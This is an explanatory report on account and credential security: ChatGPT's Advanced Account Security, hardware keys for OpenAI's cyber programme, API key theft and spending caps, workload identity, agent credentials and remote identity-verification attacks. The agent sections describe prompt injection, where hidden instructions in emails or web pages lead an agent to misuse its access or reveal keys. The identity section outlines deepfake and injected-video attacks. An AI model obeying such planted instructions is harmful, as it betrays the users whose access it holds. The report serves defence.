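An owner who has lost both login methods can enter a recovery key, but must wait 48 hours before finishing the recovery. A thief who has found the key must also wait, and the real owner could use that time to replace the recovery keys, which makes the old ones invalid. But OpenAI doesn't mention an alert when a recovery begins, so the owner might not know about the attempt.

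Users can turn Advanced Account Security off again, which brings back the password, login codes and email recovery, although The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* describes the end of password login as permanent. OpenAI says the user "may be asked" to log in again first. Unless it always asks, a thief with a copied session token could turn the setting off and later log in by one of these easier methods.

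### Hardware keys for Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI made Advanced Account Security compulsory for some members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved security specialists access to models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. It later required a physical key as well. Reports give different dates for these rules because OpenAI introduced them in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Requirement | Who had to comply |
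|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Advanced Account Security, with any accepted passkeys or security keys | Individual members using the most capable and permissive cyber models |
| 1 September | Advanced Account Security with a hardware-backed passkey | Individual members who wanted to keep their access to the most capable cyber models |
| 1 October | Advanced Account Security with at least one physical security key, and a paid plan | Existing individual members, according to OpenAI's current help pages |

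OpenAI announced the June rule when it launched Advanced Account Security and repeated it a week later in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Organisations could instead state that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication. Such a statement is weaker evidence than a check by OpenAI because it relies on the organisation's word.

OpenAI published the September rule in *GPT‑5.6* on 9 July 2026. Individual members who didn't comply would lose their special access but keep ordinary ChatGPT. In August, Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* described an email from OpenAI that still gave 1 September as the deadline.

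OpenAI's help pages now list a deadline of 1 October for existing members, with no reason given for the change. OpenAI probably allowed them an extra month. Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement had begun that day for "all" members, which is too broad because OpenAI has a separate process for organisations.

The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Individual applicants must set up Advanced Account Security before starting the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the key then protects the verified account from takeover at later logins.

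According to OpenAI, a security key must have current FIDO2 certification, a private key that nobody can copy off it, and an attestation that identifies its model. OpenAI rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, without giving a reason. A passkey on a phone or computer, or in a password manager, doesn't meet the hardware requirement.

Members can keep a synced passkey on the account as their second login method, so an attacker who took over a member's cloud account could perhaps use that passkey to log in to ChatGPT. The attacker might still not reach the special models, because members separately choose the hardware key they will use for Daybreak. How much this helps depends on how often Daybreak requires the key, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

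A member who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose access to the programme. To regain access, they must fix the problem, repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. They keep their ordinary account and chats. Starting account recovery doesn't by itself remove a member from the programme.

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule will disrupt the trade in stolen accounts. Yubico profits from the rule, but its argument is reasonable because a criminal can't send a buyer a copy of a physical key. The criminal could still sell a session token copied after login. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* identifies a related problem for programs that use the models. They couldn't run automatically if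 a person had to touch a key for every call, but requiring only one touch leaves a credential that a thief could steal afterwards.

### Stolen accounts and locked-out owners

Strict recovery rules keep out impostors, but they also lock out owners who have lost everything they need to log in. That risk can be weighed against the takeovers that MFA prevents. As a rough estimate, using the rates in Microsoft's 2022 study of business accounts, there would be about 24,000 takeovers a year among a million accounts without MFA and about 190 among a million with it.

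If one Advanced Account Security user in 400 lost both login methods in a year, and a tenth of those couldn't find their recovery keys either, 250 owners per million would permanently lose access to their accounts. That is more than the 190 takeovers per million expected with ordinary MFA. The lockout rates are invented, and consumer accounts may have a different takeover risk. But the comparison suggests that the average user gets most of the benefit from ordinary MFA and could lose more than they gain from stricter recovery.

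A journalist with confidential sources is different because skilled attackers are more likely to target the account and a takeover could expose other people. In a lockout, the journalist would lose only their saved work. The same reasoning supports compulsory keys for Trusted Access for Cyber. A criminal who takes over a member's account could then attack other people's systems, so OpenAI shouldn't leave the decision to the member alone.

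Users are much less likely to be locked out if they keep a spare key and their recovery keys away from their laptop bag, so that a single fire or theft doesn't take everything. Through OpenAI's partnership with Yubico, they can buy two keys for $68 instead of $126. They can also buy any other compatible key, or use passkeys alone if they aren't in the cyber programme.

Forrester also objects to compulsory hardware keys because companies have to ship and replace them, people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle to use them, and they may be unavailable in some countries. Yubico extended its OpenAI offer to ten more countries on 1 September, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico, which helps with supply but not with accessibility.

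Forrester suggests securely synced software passkeys, combined with continuous checks on the user's behaviour and circumstances, as a more convenient alternative to OpenAI's hardware rule. This would reduce lockouts but bring back the copyable keys that the rule excludes.

### How many people use the stronger options?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use Advanced Account Security, or how many ordinary ChatGPT accounts have a passkey or MFA. The Next Web predicts that the vast majority of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users will never turn on the strict setting. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, because the setting takes some effort and OpenAI warns about lockouts.

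FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports three billion passkeys in use. That count covers every kind of online service, and one person can have dozens of passkeys, so it doesn't show how many AI accounts have one. It does suggest that many people already know how to use passkeys, which would make it easier for AI companies to offer them to everyone by default.

Thieves already have many ordinary logins. The Next Web cites the security company Group-IB, which found more than 100,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials on criminal marketplaces. Axios mentions a much larger alleged theft, covering 20 million accounts. An optional setting protects these account holders only if they hear about it and turn it on. OpenAI could protect more of them by requiring MFA when a login looks suspicious, as Google does, without making everyone accept the strict recovery rules.

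## How should programs and AI agents authenticate?

A program that calls a model thousands of times a day can't wait for someone to tap a security key each time. MFA therefore protects the login a developer uses to create an API key, but not later use of that key. The best substitute is workload identity, which removes the need to store an API key. If a program must have one, its owner can restrict the key's permissions, cap spending on it and replace it regularly.

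### Replacing the stored key

With workload identity, the platform that runs a program, such as GitHub or a cloud company, confirms the program's identity to the AI provider. Anthropic has offered this to all its API customers since 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

Suppose a company has a nightly job on GitHub that uses Claude to review new code. An administrator tells Anthropic to trust GitHub's statements, creates a service account for the job, and writes a rule for which GitHub jobs may use that account. Each night, the exchange that Anthropic describes takes place:

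1. GitHub gives the job a signed token that identifies the repository and the version of the code that is running.
2. The job sends this token to Anthropic, along with the ID of the administrator's rule.
3. Anthropic verifies the signature with GitHub's public key and checks the details against the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. It lasts an hour by default, but the administrator can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours.
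5. The job sends the access token with each request. Anthropic's software repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

OpenAI's version works much the same way. In OpenAI's example, a job gets a token only if GitHub issued its proof, the code is in one named repository and the job is running the main branch. The exchange doesn't produce a refresh token, so a thief who copies the access token can't renew it. Customers can also use a certificate as the proof. The program must then present an accepted certificate with every request, so, much as with DPoP, the token alone isn't enough.

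Workload identity is only as secure as the platform that verifies the program's identity and the rule that determines which programs get access. If the rule accepts every repository a company owns, an attacker who controls the least protected one can get a token. Someone who can change the code of an approved job can also misuse its access. Anthropic's tokens expire sooner than an ordinary API key but have the same permissions unless the administrator restricts them.

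Old keys can also undermine a switch to workload identity. If Anthropic's software finds an API key in the program's environment, it uses the key and ignores workload identity without a warning. A company could believe it had stopped using keys while its programs still relied on one. When workload identity is configured, Codex uses it instead of an API key.

Some set-ups move the stored secret somewhere else. In WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, an agent logs in to WSO2's identity software with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the result for a Claude token. A thief who copied the agent's secret could probably get a Claude token the same way.

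### Restricting and replacing keys

Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) recommends a separate key for each program, with access only to the models and functions that program needs. The owner can then trace unusual activity to one program and revoke its key without stopping the others. Restrictions may also deter thieves, since the bots in the Stony Brook experiment left restricted AI keys alone.

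Claude customers can divide their programs among workspaces, each with its own keys and its own limits on how fast it can use each model. Restricting a key to the company's own internet addresses has the same benefits and limitations as restricting staff accounts that way.

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule. It protects against old leaks, such as the AWS keys from 2022 that still worked in 2026, but not against a thief who uses the key right away. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average. Rotation also fails if someone creates a new key and forgets to revoke the old one.

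Secret scanning can stop a key from leaking or shorten how long a leaked key works. Auth0 notes that GitHub's push protection, which is on by default, blocks code containing a recognisable secret before it reaches the repository. If a secret gets through, GitHub can notify its issuer, which can revoke it automatically. Revocation may still be too slow for AWS keys, which bots can start using within seconds, but it should work better for AI keys that thieves leave unused for weeks.

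### What a leaked credential could cost

Suppose a thief steals a credential at midnight and runs up charges at a steady $100,000 a day, a level that some cases reported by Google exceeded. That is about $69 a minute. The owner notices after seven days. If r is the rate of abuse, D the time until the owner notices, c the daily cap and τ the lifetime of a token, the largest losses are:

- r × D for a key with no limit
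- c × D for a key with a daily cap
- r × τ for a short-lived token

Most providers offer monthly caps, so the table includes a monthly cap of $6,000, which is $200 a day over 30 days. The last column allows for a delay in enforcing the cap. Google's caps for individual Gemini projects take about ten minutes to be enforced, and the customer pays for the excess, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026).

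| Stolen credential | Loss after one day | Loss after seven days | Loss after seven days if the cap acts ten minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key with no limit | $100,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| API key with a $6,000 monthly cap | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,694 |
| API key with a $200 daily cap | $200 | $1,400 | $6,261 |
| 15-minute token | $1,042 | $1,042 | $1,042 |

Any of these measures would prevent about 99% of the loss. The daily cap limits the loss most on the first day, but the thief can spend another $200 every day, so by the sixth day the total loss is higher than with the token. A cap that takes effect after a delay is much weaker against a fast thief, who would spend $200 in under three minutes each day and then another $694 before the cap took effect. That removes most of the daily cap's advantage over the monthly one. A monthly cap could also allow twice the loss if the theft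 continued into a new month.

The figure for the token assumes that the thief copied it as soon as the program received it. A token stolen at a random moment would cost about half as much, while one with Anthropic's default lifetime of an hour could cost $4,167. But malware still on the program's machine could collect a new token every 15 minutes, bringing the loss back to $700,000. A company therefore needs a cap even if it has replaced all its keys.

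A cap also stops the company's own programs once the thief has used up the day's allowance. Auth0 warns that the outage could do more financial damage than the thief's charges if important work depends on the model. A separate cap for each program would limit the disruption.

### Which providers offer hard caps?

A hard cap blocks requests once spending reaches the limit, whereas an alert only sends a message. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five new or revised spending controls from large AI and cloud companies between 18 June and 26 August 2026. One was OpenAI's hard limits, which returned on 22 July after OpenAI removed an earlier version that year. Customers with an older limit should check whether it still blocks requests.

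| Service | Hard cap? | Period | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Yes, for an organisation or project | Month | The customer must turn on enforcement |
| Claude Console | Yes, for a workspace | Month | Customers can't set one for the default workspace |
| Anthropic's gateway for Claude Code | Yes, for each developer | Day, week or month | It can't limit requests that bypass the gateway |
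| Gemini API | Yes, for a project | Month | It acts late, and the customer pays the excess |
| Mistral | Yes, for a workspace | Month | Requests fail until the next billing period or until the customer raises the cap |
| Azure OpenAI | No, only alerts | Not applicable | The customer must build any automatic stop |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not for most customers | Month, where available | Most customers must build the stop themselves |

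OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. According to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*, a workspace without its own limit falls under the organisation's. A small company that has never created a second workspace therefore can't give one program a lower limit than the rest. Anthropic's gateway is the only one of these services with a daily cap like the one in the example. Mistral, a French AI developer, has a monthly cap, according to its *Usage limits*.

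Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that an owner can lift a spend cap to get their programs working again, but the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise its amount. If the owner lifts the cap after a theft without raising the amount or revoking the stolen key, the thief can spend without a limit.

Microsoft acknowledges that Azure OpenAI lacks the hard spending limits that OpenAI offers. For Amazon Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* shows customers how to limit spending with a budget alert and a small program that blocks a team's access. The program acts only after the billing data catches up, and it blocks only the role the customer chose in advance, so a thief who created a new role could avoid it.

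Since 19 August 2026, AWS has automatically watched for unusual spending on Claude and other outside companies' models on Bedrock (AWS (2026)). This could help owners who don't use AI and wouldn't think to set a budget for it, but it only sends an alert. AWS is also giving some customers project-wide spending limits. Reaching the limit stops everything in the project, and AWS permanently deletes the project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. That risk is reasonable for an experiment but serious for a business that depends on the project.

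### Agents that act for people

A program that only calls a model needs one credential, but an agent that answers email, changes code and pays bills needs several. An attacker may be able to exploit the agent's access without stealing any of them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it may misuse its legitimate access.

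OAuth limits the damage from a credential attack by letting the user delegate only part of their access. Suppose a user wants an agent to sort their email. On the mail service's own website, they approve a token that lets the agent read and label messages but not send or delete them. The user can cancel the token without changing their password.

MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, uses OAuth for servers that an agent reaches over the internet. The agent should have a separate token for each server, and each server should reject tokens meant for another. Otherwise, a malicious calendar server could use the token it received to read the user's email. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites research that found servers with broader permissions than they needed in working MCP systems, so these protections depend on careful set-up.

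Letting an agent use its user's logged-in browser session is easier but much riskier. The agent can do everything the user can, perhaps including changing the recovery email address. The service's records don't show whether the user or the agent took an action, and the user can't cut off the agent without logging themselves out. The service also treats the session as proof that a person completed MFA, even though that person may be away while the agent works.

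An agent with its own identity avoids these problems, but the service must also identify the user it is working for. Molleti, in *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, points out that workload identity doesn't identify that user. For example, a company assistant might have access to every personnel file. If an intern asks it for a colleague's salary, the file system recognises the assistant and returns the answer. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The file system could prevent this by requiring a token that identifies both the agent and the user, and allowing only actions that both are permitted to take.

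### How a secret in a prompt spreads

People sometimes give an agent access by pasting a key into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, by five researchers at the company Corvic AI, describes what can follow in five stages:

1. **Introduction.** A user pastes a key into a message, or a developer puts one in the agent's instructions or tool settings.
2. **Propagation.** The agent's software copies the key into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages.
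3. **Trigger.** A prompt injection, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake by the model leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. **Execution.** The key's permissions allow someone to read, change, delete or publish data, or to run up charges.
5. **Persistence.** The key continues to work outside the agent, for anyone who has a copy.

Deleting the message removes only one copy of the key, and the user may have no way to find the others, so revoking the key is the only reliable remedy. Telling the model to keep the key secret isn't enough, because an attacker may get it to reveal the key.

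### Keeping credentials in a vault

Corvic's Security Vault keeps the credential away from the model. The agent gets only the name of a connection, such as "GitHub". When it sends a request through that connection, the vault adds the credential outside the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to the connection's approved address.

The researchers tested the vault in two experiments on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the environment where an agent would work and looked for ways to obtain the credential. They had decided in advance what result each test should give, and all 16 security tests gave that result.

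In the first experiment, the code had a connection to FRED, a public source of economic data. It searched environment variables, 12 common locations for credentials and other places where a key might be. It also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, but none of the replies contained the key. Two internal cloud addresses that can provide credentials did not respond.

The request to FRED failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but that is less reassuring because, without a successful request, there is no proof that the vault was attaching a working credential.

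The second experiment, with GitHub, provides better evidence. GitHub accepted the request and recognised the account, although the code had no GitHub token. Two of the repeating websites received no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it lacked one. The vault had evidently sent the token to GitHub but not to the other sites.

Sixteen tests are too few to show that the vault is secure. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random from all possible attacks, passing all 16 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 17%. They chose the tests themselves, and they work for the company that sells the vault. They didn't test what happens if an approved website redirects the request or an attacker takes control of that website. These cases matter because Docker Sandboxes, which also kept keys away from the agent, had a flaw that could send them to an attacker's server.

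The researchers also scored eight threats from 1 to 25, with and without the vault. The scores are their own judgement, but they show which threats the vault isn't designed to address.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through something the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
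| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |

An agent that can delete a GitHub project can be tricked into deleting it even if it never sees the token. The researchers therefore recommend that ordinary software, not the model, check each action against fixed rules. These rules might limit which addresses the agent can contact and how much data it can move.

A vault also stores many credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted AI applications, and advised customers to replace their credentials. A company that uses a vault needs to be able to replace all of those credentials quickly.

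### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has begun work on these problems, which its existing login guidelines don't cover. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. They ask how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

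Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would demonstrate possible answers with products companies can already buy, then publish a practical guide. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). It has since published a summary and now accepts comments continuously. Companies deploying agents today therefore have a research plan from NIST but no finished guidance.

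### Asking a person to confirm

Some actions are harmful enough that an agent shouldn't take them alone, even with the right credentials. The Corvic researchers list transfers, deletion, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive model calls.

A passkey is a good way to confirm such an action. When an agent tries to pay a supplier, the bank could show the user the amount and recipient and ask for a passkey signature. The bank should display these details itself, because a manipulated agent could misstate them. The agent can't produce the signature, but it might be able to click "Approve" in a browser it controls. The bank can also tie the request to that one payment, so that the agent can't reuse the approval for another.

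The main objection is that people approve prompts without reading them. A passkey proves that the user was there and unlocked the device, but not that they checked the amount. The more often an agent asks, the less attention each request is likely to get. Suppose a user rejects every bad request they read, but reads only one in ten when the agent sends 100 a day and nine in ten when it sends two. An attacker's request would then succeed 90% of the time at 100 requests a day and 10% of the time at two. These invented rates illustrate how extra prompts could make an agent less safe.

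Companies should therefore require confirmation only for actions that are both rare and hard to undo. An agent can save an email as a draft or move a file to a recycle bin without asking, since the user can reverse either. Small payments can also skip confirmation if there is a fixed limit on the day's total. If the bank required a passkey only for payments above $500, a manipulated agent could send 100 payments of $499 without triggering a prompt.

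## How does identity verification work, and how is it defeated?

Unlike the login methods described so far, identity verification establishes who a person is, usually by comparing a live selfie with an identity document. Most people go through it once, when they open an account or start a job, and perhaps again if they lose access.

### A remote check, step by step

In the identity-proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63A-4 (2025), Temoshok and colleagues require a service to check both that the evidence is genuine and that it belongs to the applicant. On a phone, this typically involves the following steps, though their order varies:

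1. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card. The app takes the picture live and looks for signs that the physical document is there, not a copy on a screen.
2. Software checks the document's layout and security features. It also compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable lines, since a forger may change one and forget the other.
3. If the document has a chip, the phone may read it. The issuing government has digitally signed the data on the chip, and the service verifies that signature.
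4. The applicant takes a selfie, and a liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera. A passive test only analyses the image, while an active one asks the applicant to do something, such as turn their head.
5. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document or chip.
6. The service looks up the applicant's details in official records, or in commercial records based on them. It also checks that the person hasn't died.
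7. If everything matches, the service opens the account, registers a login method and sends a notice to a confirmed address or phone number. The notice explains how to object, so it may be how a victim of identity theft finds out.

Reading a passport's chip detects forgery much better than inspecting a photograph of the passport, because changing even one letter of the name would invalidate the digital signature on the chip's data, however good the document looked. But unlike a smart card, a passport doesn't require a PIN, so a stolen one passes this test, and the service still needs the selfie to check that the passport belongs to the person presenting it.

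NIST doesn't let services verify people by asking personal questions, such as where they used to live. It recommends that services help applicants who lack the usual documents, for example by providing trained staff who can consider other evidence.

### NIST's identity assurance levels

NIST grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A bank or phone account can be fair evidence, a driving licence is normally strong, and a passport with a signed chip is superior. The three identity assurance levels (IALs) combine these grades with different ways of checking who owns the evidence.

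| Level | Evidence | How applicants show it is theirs | Where | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any grade | A face comparison or a code sent to a confirmed address, among other ways | Online or in person | Automated sign-ups, invented identities and use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | A face comparison, a posted code or a login to a related digital account, depending on the evidence | Online or in person | The same, plus basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
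| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison, with a trained agent present | In person, or at a kiosk the service controls | More sophisticated forgery, theft and deception |

An account can reach IAL2 without a selfie, because a code sent by post is enough to verify some types of identity evidence. Temoshok and colleagues warn that relatives or close associates could intercept the letter. The service must therefore record which method it used and make that information available to websites that rely on the check.

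The guidelines also limit error rates. Software that checks documents may accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Face comparison may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 pairs of different people and miss at most one in 100 genuine matches. Liveness tests must stop more than 93% of impostors. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* traces the 10% limits to a recommendation the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made after an earlier round of tests.

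### Which tests stop which attacks?

A fraudster doesn't have to beat every step, because most methods of cheating pass several of them honestly.

| Attack | Document check | Liveness test | Face comparison | Records lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document with the attacker's own photo | May stop it | No help | No help | Stops an invented identity, but not a real person's details |
| Stolen document and the attacker's own face | No help | No help | Should stop it | Little help |
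| Stolen document and a mask, photo or screen held to the camera | No help | May stop it | No help if the likeness is good | Little help |
| Stolen document and synthetic video fed in behind the camera | No help | May stop it | No help if the likeness is good | Little help |
| A real person, paid to pass the check | No help | No help | No help | No help |

Forgers can alter a genuine document, which the FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) calls tampering, or make a new one, which it calls a counterfeit. Either way, the attacker can put their own photo on the document, so a real selfie of the attacker matches it.

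When an attacker presents a mask or a screen to a real camera, the verification system can detect the mask's edge or the screen's glare. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with other video, so these signs are absent. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes looking for the software that supplies the false video rather than for flaws in the picture.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes services that accept an applicant if the face matches the document and the video seems live. A live face swap can defeat both tests because it gives the attacker the victim's face and makes that face follow the attacker's movements, including a turn of the head if the service asks for one.

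NIST requires services to check the video for manipulation and for signs that it didn't come from a real camera. Staff on video calls must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) studies another source of evidence, the phone's motion sensors, which record how somebody moves the phone while taking the selfie. According to the paper, two European standards, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, also call for evidence from outside the video.

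### Rented and sold accounts

When a real person is paid to pass the check, the test results are all correct, because the document is genuine, the face is live and the two match. The person then sells the account, or rents it out and stays available for later checks. Some people help an attacker pass the check without knowing it. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a person who submits their documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer.

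There don't seem to be reliable figures on how many verified accounts people sell or rent. More accurate identity checks wouldn't reduce that number, so a service has to make the accounts harder to transfer or less useful to a buyer.

A service can limit each person to one account by comparing a new applicant's face with those it has on file. NIST allows this if no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match. A staff member must review any match before the service refuses the applicant, who might be an existing user's twin. A person could still sell one account, but not dozens on the same service.

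Requiring a hardware key would slow account sales, and asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times would catch many buyers. Selfies work less well against account rentals, because the owner can take one when asked.

### What recent tests found

DHS tested commercial products in three groups in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Face comparison did best and document checks did worst.

Volunteers tested 16 face-comparison systems on three models of phone, with 1,632 people taking part, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons between different people. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems failed to recognise more than half of genuine users.

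Most strangers look nothing alike, so face-matching systems can easily tell them apart. Comparing people of similar demographics is a more realistic test, because a criminal with many stolen documents can pick the one whose photo looks most like them. When DHS made these comparisons, the median system produced about 11 times as many false matches as it did for strangers in general. The vendor Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of demographically similar people, or one in 5,000.

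The document test covered seven systems. *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), by Microblink, one of the vendors, says DHS used more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states. Only Microblink's system met the minimum standards for both detecting fakes and accepting genuine documents. It accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's system accepted 13.79% of fakes but refused only 0.6% of genuine documents.

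Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake document was more likely to pass than a genuine one.

In the liveness test, only one of 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Among the six active systems, Identy.io's stopped every attack but refused 6% of genuine users and took about 18 seconds.

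Identity checks may refuse genuine users more often at home than in a laboratory. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on images of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set all nine to refuse 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven refused fewer than 3% on every phone. Four met that standard with an app that took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One system refused nobody in good light but 66% of iPhone users in the dark.

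The best recent evidence on injected video is a small experiment at Brno University of Technology. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded six volunteers in 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which a live face swap was injected into the video stream after the camera. Their system required random actions, such as turning the head or smiling. It accepted two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%).

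The actions made fakes easier to detect. While people sat still, the detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session 88% of the time. Over the whole series of actions, this rose to 99%. However, covering part of the face made one of the two face-swap tools harder to detect than sitting still did, perhaps because that tool can cope with objects in front of the face. Each action also took slightly longer in attack sessions, typically 3.6 to 4 seconds compared with 3.1 in genuine ones.

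Two successes in 72 are consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%, and the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time. The experiment is more useful as a reason to retest each requested action against new tools than as a measure of how often deepfakes succeed.

### Illustration: 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a service, of whom 99,000 are honest and 1,000 have forged documents. These applicant numbers are invented. The first two rows use rates from the DHS test, and the third uses the highest error rates NIST allows. For now, the example includes only the document check.

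| Document check | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents refused | Fraudsters admitted | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 9 | 3,119 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 138 | 594 |
| NIST's limits | 10% | 10% | 100 | 9,900 |

Choosing Microblink over Incode would keep out 129 more fraudsters but turn away about 2,500 more honest people, or roughly 20 for each extra fraudster. Three-quarters of the people refused would be honest, so a refusal is weak evidence of fraud, and the service needs an appeals process.

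If each attempt were independent, a forger allowed ten attempts would have about an 8% chance of getting past Microblink's system and a 77% chance of getting past Incode's. Honest people may gain less from retrying, because the earlier DHS tests found that results depended on the phone and on which state had issued the document. Someone with a bad combination of phone and issuing state could fail every time.

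Now suppose the fraudsters use different methods: 400 have forged documents, 400 have stolen documents and a mask or screen, and 200 are real people paid to pass the checks. The service uses Microblink's document check, Paravision's passive liveness test set to refuse 0.5% of genuine users, and a face comparison that misses 1% of genuine matches. Assume that the errors are independent and that any mask passing the liveness test also matches the photo on the document.

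The service would admit about three of the forgers, seven of the people with masks or screens, and 191 of the paid applicants. It would refuse about 4,550 honest people. Paid applicants would make up 95% of the fraudsters admitted, though that share depends on the invented mix of fraudsters. Even perfect document and liveness tests would keep out only about ten more fraudsters.

### Why a verified account needs a strong login

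A check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later. The service in the example would have about 94,400 honest, verified customers. At the rates in Microsoft's 2022 study of business accounts, criminals would take over about 2,300 of those accounts in a year if none had MFA, and about 18 if all did.

Without MFA, stolen accounts would therefore outnumber fraudulently opened ones by about 11 to one. Thieves wouldn't need a forged document or a face swap, because a password or a copied session token would get them into an account that had already passed verification. Verification also makes an account more attractive to steal if it gives access to something valuable.

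A strong login can't make up for a poor identity check. If a fraudster passes the check with a forged licence and registers a security key, the key protects the fraudster's account.

NIST connects identity verification to authentication at several points. A service must require at least AAL2, NIST's middle level of login security, before showing someone the personal information in their account. It should ideally register the person's login method in the same protected session as the identity check. If the applicant returns later to register it, the service must use a code issued during the first session or a biometric comparison to confirm that it's the same person. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the real person to pass the identity check and then register their own login method.

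### Workers hired under false identities

North Korea's government earns money by placing its citizens in remote technology jobs at foreign companies under other people's identities. An employer usually sends a new worker a laptop, so these workers need an address in the country where they claim to live. An accomplice there runs a "laptop farm", a home full of company laptops that the workers control from abroad.

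US agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas between 21 and 25 September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Prosecutors accused two Americans of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity. That averages about $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs probably didn't last long. The workers used stolen and purchased identities. The Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in all.

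These workers also use AI to get through the hiring process. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews.

MFA does almost nothing against a false hire, because the employer gives the worker a real account and the means to log in. The company manages the laptop, which connects from the expected country. If the login requires someone to touch a security key, an accomplice with the laptop can do it. An AI company that hires remote engineers could give an impostor the same account and equipment, which is another reason to restrict access to model weights and require a second person's approval.

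A background check may not catch an applicant who is using someone else's identity, because it examines that other person's history. Comparing the applicant's face with the photo on an identity document is more likely to catch them, but someone who has sold their identity could take the selfie and let the buyer do the job.

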